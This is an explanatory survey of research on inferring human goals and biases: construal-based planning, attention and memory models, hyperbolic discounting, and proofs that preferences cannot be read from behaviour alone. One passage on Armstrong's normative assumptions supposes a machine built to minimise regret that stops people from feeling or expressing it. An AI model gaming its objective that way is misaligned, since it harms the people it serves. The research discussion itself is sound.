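### Choosing what to keep in mind

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture a construal. In their theory, value-guided construal, a person keeps in mind the set of objects that gives the best balance between a good plan and a simple picture. The value of a construal $C$ is

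$$V(C) = U(\pi_C) - |C|$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the plan that would be best if only the objects in the construal $C$ existed, $U(\pi_C)$ is the utility of this plan in the real situation, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in $C$. The theory is a case of resource rationality, with a penalty for each object held in mind.

Suppose the motorway would take 20 minutes tonight and the back road 28, but roadworks add 15 minutes to the motorway and a level crossing adds 2 to the back road. Utility is minus the travel time, and keeping one item in mind is as bad for the driver as one minute on the road.

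| Items in mind | Route she picks | Actual time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Motorway | 35 | −35 |
| Crossing | Motorway | 35 | −36 |
| Roadworks | Back road | 30 | −31 |
| Both | Back road | 30 | −32 |

Her best construal contains only the roadworks, because only they affect her decision. She should think about the roadworks, even though she will never reach them, and ignore the obstacle she will drive over.

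Ho and colleagues assume that people choose construals by the softmax rule. At β = 1, the driver would have the roadworks in mind 98% of the time and the crossing 27% of the time. At β = 10, the value used for the study's main predictions, she would almost never think of the crossing. The randomness is in what she notices. Once she has a construal, she plans with it as if it were complete.

### What people noticed in mazes

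To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people recruited online steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that, under the theory, they should keep in mind. Ratings were about 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in an obstacle's predicted probability of being kept in mind.

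Useful obstacles are often close to the route, where people might notice them anyway. Four more mazes therefore included obstacles that, like the roadworks, affected the best route but lay far from it. The obstacles disappeared once people started moving, and 78 people later had to say which of two places had contained an obstacle. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in the theory's prediction.

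To check whether these obstacles were just easier to remember, the researchers showed the same patterns for the same length of time to people who were only waiting for a red dot to appear. Another group followed a trail of markers along a route that someone else had chosen. Neither group had to plan. After the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered.

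In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The 346 people in these experiments tended to uncover the obstacles that the theory picks out and look at them for longer.

The researchers also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search program ran into it. Across nine measures of attention and memory, leaving out value-guided construal always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. In the first experiment, however, an obstacle's distance from the path the person took mattered about twice as much.

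### Finding a good construal

Gigerenzer's objection to resource rationality applies to this theory. The researchers' program found the best of the 128 possible construals of seven obstacles by making a plan with each one, which is more work than making a single plan with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues offer the theory as an account of which objects people keep in mind and do not specify how people select those objects.

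Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest a procedure that takes less mental effort, in which a person starts with an almost empty mental picture and imagines following the obvious route. When her next imagined step runs into an object, she adds that object to the picture and plans again. She may also forget objects she hasn't needed for a while.

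Our driver might imagine taking the motorway, think of the roadworks, switch to the back road and think of the crossing. She would have thought of both, whereas value-guided construal leaves out the crossing. If she had imagined the back road first, she would never have thought of the roadworks.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle in the two hidden-obstacle experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. For memory, the two models did about equally well (0.95 and 0.93).

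A new experiment used scenes in which the models disagree. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing off objects, then recalled where some of the objects were. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore objects that deflected the ball without changing which bucket it fell into, but people remembered them well. Recall correlated at 0.84 with the new model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. Predicting a ball's path differs from planning a route, but this result and the data on uncovered obstacles together suggest that people build their mental picture of a scene as they go.

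In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that attention spills over from relevant obstacles to irrelevant ones nearby. They changed the original theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares, and this version fitted people's awareness better than the original in all three data sets. The amount of spillover varied considerably from person to person.

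Noticing the wrong obstacles did not seem to slow people down. They were faster in mazes where their awareness differed more from the original theory's predictions. But the mazes were easy, and people solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds without straying far from the best path.

People may also stick with a mental picture of a task that has worked for them before. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people behaved as if both including detail and switching between pictures took effort. A person's experience can therefore affect what she overlooks in a new situation.

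### The driver who ignores ice

Someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such habits to value-guided construal and then try to infer them from a person's driving. The probability that a driver adopts construal $C$ becomes

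$$P(C \mid \lambda) \propto e^{V(C) + \sum_i \lambda_i n_i(C)}$$

where $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in the construal, such as patches of ice, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. A negative λ is a bias towards ignoring it.

The study uses a simple driving game. The driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4.

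Suppose one patch of ice lies between cones and another between parked cars. A driver who slips loses 4 points on average at the cones and 80 at the cars. The loss is larger at the cars because a driver who crashes loses 100 points and also misses the 100 for arriving. The driver also loses 1 point for each patch kept in mind. We ignore the small penalty for steering round the patches.

A driver without a bias keeps the patch between the cones in mind 95% of the time, because doing so gains her 4 − 1 = 3 points. If her λ for ice is −10, the total falls to −7 and she almost always overlooks that patch. She still notices the patch between the parked cars, because its total is 80 − 1 − 10 = 69. At λ = −100, she overlooks both and risks a crash. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a simulated driver who crosses one of two icy patches at λ = −10 and both at λ = −100.

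### Working back from the driving to the bias

An observer sees the driving but not the construal behind it, so the method adds up all the possibilities. For a trip consisting of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the probability is

$$P(\text{trip} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid \lambda) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the probability of the driver's actions if she had construal $C$ in mind throughout the trip. The method then looks for the values of λ that make the observed trips most probable.

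For example, suppose a driver would cross the patch between the cones 5% of the time if she had it in mind and 90% of the time if she didn't. Without a bias, the probability that she crosses it is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 9%. With λ = −10, it is about 90%. Seeing her cross it once therefore favours this bias over no bias by roughly ten to one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers. Each driver's biases for ice, cones and parked cars were drawn at random between −50 and 50. Each driver made 125 trips through 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but was much less accurate for parked cars.

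A driver's bias about parked cars is harder to infer from her trips. She loses 200 points for overlooking a car directly ahead, but only 1 point for keeping it in mind. This difference outweighs even a bias of −50, so she notices the car whether her λ is −50, 0 or 50. If a car is out of her way, noticing it doesn't change her driving. A stronger version of this bias would still be the most dangerous of the three.

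### Why not assume that she likes ice?

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that a person sees the whole situation and acts almost optimally. It could explain our driver's behaviour by inferring that she finds driving on ice rewarding. Even if that inference is false, it might predict her driving well enough.

Banerjee and colleagues found a scene where it doesn't. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a λ of −10 for ice, and gave the standard method the correct rewards for everything else. The method could add a bonus for driving on the ice between the cones and adjust the discount rate and the amount of choice noise. The simulated driver used two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver used one and largely avoided the other, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

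A driver who overlooks ice plans as if her car couldn't slip, but one who likes ice still plans for slipping. Adding a bonus for ice to a model of the driver therefore doesn't reproduce the first driver's mistakes. The researchers looked for a scene that showed this difference, so their result doesn't measure how often the standard method would fail on ordinary roads.

### Scenes from real roads

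In real traffic, the number of construals quickly becomes unmanageable, since sixteen nearby vehicles allow more than 65,000. To apply their method to ten scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a driver keeps only one other vehicle in mind, which left 166 construals in total. To predict what a driver would do under a given construal, they took a neural network that had already learned to drive in a simulator and hid from it the other vehicles that the construal left out.

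The researchers then simulated 215 drivers whose attention depended in different ways on how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, its direction of travel relative to their own, and whether it was approaching. The method reliably recovered the drivers' biases from 80 nine-second trips each, or 12 minutes of driving per driver.

The method inferred the biases of simulated drivers only, though the other vehicles in these scenes moved as the real ones had. These drivers also kept the same construal for a whole trip, while a real driver looks around and may notice a car halfway through a manoeuvre.

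### Acting on a fading memory

People can also notice an important fact and then forget it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of a person looking for a misplaced phone. She may search several unlikely places because she has forgotten where she last used it, although each place makes sense given what she remembers.

Their model has three parts. The person keeps a record of what she has seen and done, and parts of it fade at random. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly to what is left:

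$$\tilde b(s) = P(s \mid \tilde h)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the faded record and $\tilde b(s)$ is the probability she assigns to state $s$. Finally, she chooses actions that suit this belief state, with some noise from the softmax rule.

Normally, a person who uses Bayes' rule can update her last belief with each new observation and then discard the observation. In this model, she has to recalculate from the whole record each time, because old entries may have changed. If she forgets something she saw ten steps ago, she also loses every conclusion she drew from it.

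The simulated task is a T-shaped maze with a small room at the bottom. An object in the room, such as a ball, shows which arm leads to the reward. The person must look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm, and she earns more if she gets there quickly. At every step, each of her recorded sightings of the object has probability θ of turning into a blank.

At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of still being remembered three steps later (0.6³). If she had also seen the object at each of the three steps before that sighting, the chance that she still remembers at least one sighting would be 40%, so extra looks can be worth the time.

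For each of 11 values of θ, the researchers had a computer learn the best policy by trial and error, so the simulated people allow for their own forgetfulness. With perfect memory, they glance at the object and go straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 they stay to look at it several times, and at θ = 0.7 they set off, forget and go back to check. At θ = 1 they pick an arm at random without looking. The lingering and turning back are sensible responses to a poor memory, though someone watching might take them for random errors.

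### Inferring how much someone forgets

An observer who wants to estimate θ doesn't know what the person still remembers, and the number of possible records grows rapidly with each step. Zhu, Katt and Kaski handle this with a nested particle filter. A particle is a weighted guess. The outer particles are guesses about θ, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about the person's current record. The filter works as follows:

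1. It starts with equal weights on the possible values of θ.
2. At each step, it adds what the person has just seen and done to every imagined record, then blanks out sightings at random with the probability θ that belongs to that record.
3. It calculates the belief state that follows from each record, and how likely someone with that belief and that θ would be to make the move the person actually made.
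4. It multiplies the weight of each record by this likelihood. It multiplies the weight of each θ by the average likelihood across its records, counting each record by its weight.
5. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and waits for the next move.

Step 4 gives each value $\theta_i$ the new weight

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, P(a \mid \tilde b_{ij}, \theta_i)$$

where $a$ is the observed move and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of record $j$ among those that belong to $\theta_i$.

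Suppose θ is either 0 or 0.7, with equal probability. A woman sees the ball, walks two steps towards the arms and turns back. A person who remembers the ball would turn back 1% of the time, and a person who has forgotten it 80%. If θ is 0, she must still remember the ball, so the likelihood of her turning back is 1%. If θ is 0.7, she has a 9% chance of still remembering the ball after two steps, so the likelihood is 0.09 × 1% + 0.91 × 80%, or 73%. The probability that θ is 0.7 therefore rises from 50% to about 99%. The filter also shows that she has almost certainly forgotten the ball, which would be useful to a helper.

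Zhu, Katt and Kaski tested the filter on simulated people with values of θ from 0 to 1. The average error in the estimate had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, and was below 0.01 after 100. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three attempts at the maze. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

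The test conditions favoured the method. The filter was given the maze, the rewards, the way memories fade, the correct policy for each of the 11 possible values of θ, and everything the person had seen. It only had to infer θ and which memories had faded.

### An assistant for forgetful people

The researchers then trained an AI assistant that uses the filter's estimates to choose how to help. The assistant is told which arm is correct but not how well the person remembers. At each step it can do nothing, remind the person of something she saw earlier, or tell her where to go. Both kinds of help incur a penalty, which is larger for telling her where to go.

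The assistant learned to leave the person alone when θ was 0.3 or less. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave more reminders and directions, often just before the person had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied mainly on directions, since the person would probably forget a reminder immediately.

The simulated people always believed a reminder, and they followed directions only when they were unsure what to do. Real people may ignore a correct reminder or resent being told where to go. The results cover which help the assistant chose, but not how much more often people reached the right arm because of it.

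### Overlooked or forgotten?

Both teams tested their inference methods only on simulated people, who behaved exactly as the models assume. The maze experiments with real people support the idea that people plan with simplified pictures, but the evidence came from people's reports, memories and mouse movements. Nobody used those experiments to infer a person's attentional bias from her route.

People overlook things and forget them. Suppose a woman drives into a closed road after passing a sign announcing the closure. A modeller who considers only attention will conclude that she ignores signs, while one who considers only memory will conclude that she forgets quickly. Her other actions may help to show whether she missed the sign or forgot it. If she never took it in, she has no reason to check the route. If she read it and remembers only that one of the roads is closed, she might stop to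 look it up, as the simulated people with θ = 0.7 went back to look at the ball. The time since she passed the sign should also matter if she forgot it, but not if she never noticed it.

Both methods also assume that the observer knows what the person wants. If the woman might have had some reason to visit the closed road, the observer has to infer her goal as well as her mistake.

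## Inferring what people want from biased choices

To infer a person's goal and mistakes together, an observer needs a model of how the two combine to produce behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents one for people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. One of its examples is someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

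### The walk past the donut shop

The model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

A larger $k$ means a more impatient person. Suppose a woman has a $k$ of 1 and each step is a day. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 to her now, so she would rather wait the extra day. When the 30th day comes, she prefers the $100. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same factor γ.

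A naive planner assumes that she will always rank her options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts her later choices.

Suppose a woman is walking to a vegetarian café five steps away, and the route passes a donut shop three steps away. The café is worth 18 to her, a donut is worth 10, and $k$ is 1 per step. At the start, the café's discounted value is 18/6 = 3 and the donut's is 10/4 = 2.5, so she sets off for the café. Two steps later, the donut's value is 10/2 = 5 and the café's is 18/4 = 4.5. If she is naive, she eats a donut she hadn't planned to eat. If she is sophisticated, she knows from the start that she would eat a donut if she took the short route. She instead takes a six-step detour to the café that avoids the shop, because its value at the start is 18/7 = 2.57, compared with 2.5 for the donut.

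In the formal model, the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$ at delay $d$ is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the undiscounted utility of the action, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The person chooses by applying the softmax rule to these values at $d$ = 0. The naive planner predicts her next action $a'$ using the delay $d+1$. The sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, which is what she will actually use when she gets there.

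### Working back from the walk

The observer starts with a prior over the person's utilities, her beliefs about which shops are open, her $k$, her rationality parameter β, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. For each combination of these, the model gives the probability of the observed walk, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over them.

Suppose the observer sees the woman set off for the café but turn into the donut shop. If she is naive, has a $k$ of 1 and chooses with little noise, she would set off for the café only if it were worth more than 1.5 donuts to her, and would turn aside only if it were worth less than 2. So if a donut is worth 10 to her, the café is worth between 15 and 20. An observer who allowed only for choice noise would have to conclude that she is very erratic.

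In another example, the same person goes for three walks, eating at a donut chain on two of them and taking the detour to the café on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. To see how this is possible, suppose that someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted has a 70% chance of eating a donut on each of the two donut walks and a 40% chance of taking the detour on the other. For someone who prefers donuts, who would take the detour only by mistake, these chances are 95% and 15%. The probability of all three choices is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196 if she prefers the café and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.135 if she prefers donuts. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that she prefers the café is 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.135), or about 59%.

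With less choice noise, a donut lover would be less likely to take the detour by mistake. If that probability fell from 15% to 5%, the posterior probability of a café preference would be 81%. This posterior also rose in Evans and colleagues' model when they made high noise less likely in the prior. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the walker preferred the café. Many of them therefore weren't just counting visits, since counting would have led them to infer a preference for donuts. But 27 out of 50 could easily happen if everyone had guessed at random, so the result doesn't show that people lean towards the café.

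People's explanations of single walks depended on what they knew about the walker. One group of 120 people knew that she was familiar with the area and had seen her go to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations, and many thought the walker had a false belief or particular tastes. For example, she might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed, or she might not have known about a nearer donut shop. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, like the one between 15 and 20 above.

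The model gives each explanation a probability, which later walks can change. For example, if the woman makes the same detour the day after finding the noodle shop closed, she was probably not looking for noodles.

The walkers in these experiments were imaginary, so the tests compare the model's inferences with people's inferences, not with what anyone actually wanted. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

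### When the observer knows the bias

Even if we know exactly how a person discounts future rewards, we may not be able to infer what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k$ = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive planner buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

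An observer who knows her $k$ and β and sees how often she goes home can use the softmax rule to work out that exercising is worth −1 to her at that moment. It would also be worth −1 to a second woman who mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Before joining, the first woman would want her later self to exercise, because at that point exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her, but it would be worth −0.5 to the second. Joining doesn't show which of the two she is either, since the second woman might just like owning a membership.

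Under exponential discounting this ambiguity would be harmless, because whatever is best at the gym was also best beforehand. No other form of discounting guarantees this. Skalse and Abate prove that, with other forms, a person's behaviour in one environment generally doesn't reveal enough about her rewards to identify the best policy. Seeing her in a different environment may help, for instance one where she can commit today to exercising tomorrow, which only the first woman would want to do.

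### Any goal fits any behaviour

So far the observer has considered only a few kinds of planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that if a person's planner could be anything at all, the observer can infer nothing about her goals from her behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a woman can have a donut or a salad for lunch and prefers one of them. A planner turns each possible preference into one of the two choices, so there are only four possible planners.

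| Planner | Choice if she prefers donuts | Choice if she prefers salad |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Donut | Salad |
| Anti-rational | Salad | Donut |
| Always donut | Donut | Donut |
| Always salad | Salad | Salad |

The four planners and two preferences make eight combinations, and she eats a donut in four of them. She prefers donuts in two of those four and salad in the other two. If all eight were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers donuts is 50% both before and after the observer sees her lunch. Seeing her eat a thousand more donuts would not change that probability, because the same four combinations predict all of those choices.

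The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour π, there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function $R$ it is given, so no behaviour can rule out any reward function.

In the first section, two days of roadworks could help show whether a driver loved the view from the back road or was misinformed about the motorway. This was possible only because both explanations assumed that she pursued her goal sensibly. If her planner can be anything, watching her in new situations doesn't help the observer, because every reward function can be paired with some planner that fits her behaviour there too.

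Because of this ignorance, a machine that acts on her behalf could serve her badly. Suppose the lunch she prefers has a reward of 1 and the other −1. If the machine picks one, it may lose her 2 points. If it tosses a coin, it loses her 1 point on average, whichever lunch she prefers. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies more generally that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

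### Does a preference for simplicity help?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then construct three explanations that are simple but absurd.

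Suppose a woman eats a donut when she passes the shop and a salad when she doesn't.

1. The indifferent planner ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour. Her reward is zero whatever she does.
2. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Her reward is 1 for eating a donut when she passes the shop, 1 for eating a salad when she doesn't, and 0 for anything else.
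3. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does, and 0 for anything else.

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. A machine that accepted the first would infer that nothing matters to her. One that accepted the second would infer that everything she does is exactly right, and one that accepted the third would try to make her do something else.

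These explanations are simple because we can turn a program for her true planner and reward function into a program for any of them. Suppose the shortest program for the true pair is a million bits long. Running it produces her behaviour, and perhaps 100 more bits would add a zero reward and a planner that ignores it. The indifferent explanation then needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

This step alone doesn't show that Occam's razor fails. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation 100 bits longer than the true pair is about 10³⁰ times less likely. The argument also requires the true pair to be considerably longer than the shortest description of her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and give three reasons.

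Their first reason is that a reasonable account of human biases must be very detailed. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of the effect in each case. Their second reason is that people disagree about what is rational, and some have changed their minds after hearing arguments about a famous decision problem. An account of someone's biases must therefore settle questions that her behaviour leaves open. Their third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

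These reasons are suggestive but not decisive. The true planner and reward function could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate very complex behaviour. A physicist could replace any theory with a list of events, but the list would usually be much longer. Similarly, if people's brains contain something like goals and a planner, describing behaviour in those terms might be shorter than listing it. Otherwise, the shortest program may not divide into a planner and a reward function.

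The argument is more convincing for exact opposites. If a planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, then an anti-planner, which does the reverse of what the planner would do, also fits it when paired with the negative of that reward function. A program that finds the smallest number in a list is about as short as one that finds the largest, so favouring simpler explanations hardly helps to distinguish someone who pursues her goals from someone who always acts against them.

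The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as "0" and every other pair has an extremely long description. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which a short program can ignore a reward, pick a maximum or reverse a sign. Most ordinary languages meet this requirement, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. They also call a planner–reward pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this second sense formally, because a precise definition would probably solve the whole problem.

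In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. In another, they suggest looking at how a person reaches her decisions. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet, either because she wants to win his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she called because she calculated from the cards that her chances were good, and she wants him to win if she called because his confidence made her think she would probably lose. Someone who could read her thoughts could tell which it was, but would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

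### Which parts are mistakes?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in 2015. He supposes that we have a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The problem is to use the table to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical difficulties of collecting and analysing data, but he thinks it is still unsolved.

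The table predicts everything the person does, so a machine could use it to imitate her perfectly. To do better than she does, the machine must distinguish her mistakes from the behaviour that reflects what she wants. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't make this distinction, because accurate predictions include her mistakes. Christiano doubts that a complete model of human mistakes would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

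He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people do roughly the right thing. But for tasks such as designing a city or running a company, he suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the question more directly. It argues that people have values that can't be compared on a single scale, and that they construct some of their preferences when they have to choose. If so, there may be no single reward function to find.

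### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. For example, almost everyone thinks that people who offer to pay more because their social security number is high are making a mistake, not expressing a preference. Evans and colleagues' model also relies on normative assumptions, since it considers only planners who pursue their utilities, with deviations due to noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

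An observer can also narrow the choice by watching tasks where the goal is known. Suppose that in the lunch example, the observer knows the woman wants a donut on Monday and a salad on Tuesday, and sees her get what she wants on both days. Only the rational planner does this. If she then eats a donut on Wednesday, the observer can conclude that she wanted one. This works only if she uses the same planner every day, and it may not extend to other kinds of decisions, since someone who chooses her lunch sensibly may still plan badly for retirement.

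It is also hard to be sure of someone's exact goal. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, points out that researchers can pay people in lottery tickets. Under expected utility theory, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, even for someone who wouldn't value $200 twice as much as $100. But this doesn't hold under prospect theory, because its decision weights are not proportional to probabilities. So knowing the goal this way requires an assumption about the planner.

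An observer may instead assume that the person is close to optimal. This excludes the anti-rational planner and lets the observer learn even from imperfect people. If an expert takes the motorway, the observer learns only that it is at least as good as the back road. If a beginner takes the back road, and the observer knows that beginners lose at most five minutes through their mistakes, then the motorway is better by at most five minutes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of possible reward functions. But the assumption doesn't suit the smoker, whose behaviour is far from what they want.

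The smoker's regret may be more informative. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post, Armstrong considers treating expressions of regret as true. Suppose a woman receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says she is happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. Let $z$ be how much more she values the sword than the phone. Let $x$ be how much more reward she gets from saying "happy" than "unhappy" after receiving the sword, and $y$ the same after receiving the phone. A rational woman who speaks this way must have $x \ge 0$ and $y \le 0$, and an anti-rational one must have $x \le 0$ and $y \ge 0$. Neither result constrains $z$, because she didn't choose the gift. If the observer assumes she means what she says, then $z \ge 0$.

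She could still be anti-rational, meaning she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails at lying. Seeing her try to get the sword would be evidence against this. She might be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that requires a more complicated planner, so a preference for simplicity does help here.

Armstrong thinks the assumption only partly works. A person may praise a disappointing present to avoid hurting a relative, so the observer would need to know when to disregard such remarks. Instead of giving people what they want, a machine designed only to minimise regret might stop them from feeling or expressing it. A later post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, considers asking people directly about their values, but people sometimes lie, and their opinions about themselves are biased too.

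### Learning the planner from data

With the right assumptions, a machine might learn a person's biases without being given a list to choose from. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that gave a positive or negative reward. Some planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended. Each of these six types also had a version with softmax noise.

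The researchers replaced the planner with a neural network that took a grid and its rewards as input and predicted how the person would move. They assumed that each simulated person planned the same way on every grid, and they compared two ways of training the network.

In the first method, the researchers train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on 7,000 grids where the rewards are known. They then keep the network unchanged and adjust the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its output matches the person's behaviour there.

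The second method assumes the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners. The researchers then adjust the network and the unknown rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 grids. Because the network starts nearly optimal, it is less likely to end up modelling an absurd planner.

The researchers scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

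| Method | Score without noise | Score with noise | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax behaviour | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without either assumption | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
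| Exact planning method instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

The version with neither assumption inferred nearly useless rewards, as we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, but it predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the other two learned planners. This supports Christiano's point that better predictions of behaviour don't necessarily reveal a person's goals.

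With either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than assuming optimal or softmax behaviour. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that errors introduced by the neural network outweigh this benefit. For a perfect planner, the exact method scored 98.1%, while the networks that learned the planner scored 86.9% and 88.5%. That conclusion holds only for people who choose without noise. With noise, the exact method scored far lower than either learned planner, apparently because it allowed for too little noise. An exact method with a better noise setting might beat both, so the comparison doesn't settle whether learning a planner is worthwhile.

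The test was also fairly easy, and all the people in it were simulated. To score well, a method mostly had to find the square with the highest reward, and many of the biased people eventually went there. The smoker's case is harder because the bias hides what the smoker wants.

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He also came to think that the softmax rule is often a reasonable choice, since it gives every action some chance and makes better ones more likely. He now expects a helpful machine to learn what people want mostly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and only a little by watching what they do.

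### Narrower questions since 2019

Later researchers have mostly added assumptions instead of trying to learn a planner with as few as possible. Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution adapts to a person's habits but takes her goal as given, as does the method Banerjee and colleagues used to infer drivers' attention. But a model of the planner may not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which a small error in the model causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred reward.

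Most of these methods also assume that a person follows a fixed rule, although people's behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning what works.

Learning can itself be biased. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer could detect this. Suppose a woman chooses between two cafés every day. She draws a possible success rate for each at random from her current beliefs and goes to the café with the higher rate. The first café serves a good lunch on 80% of days and the second on 40%, but she notices only half of the good lunches. She therefore notices good lunches as often as an unbiased woman whose cafés serve them on 40% and 20% of days. An observer who sees only where they eat can never tell the two women apart. The bias does little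 harm here, since the first café seems better to both women.

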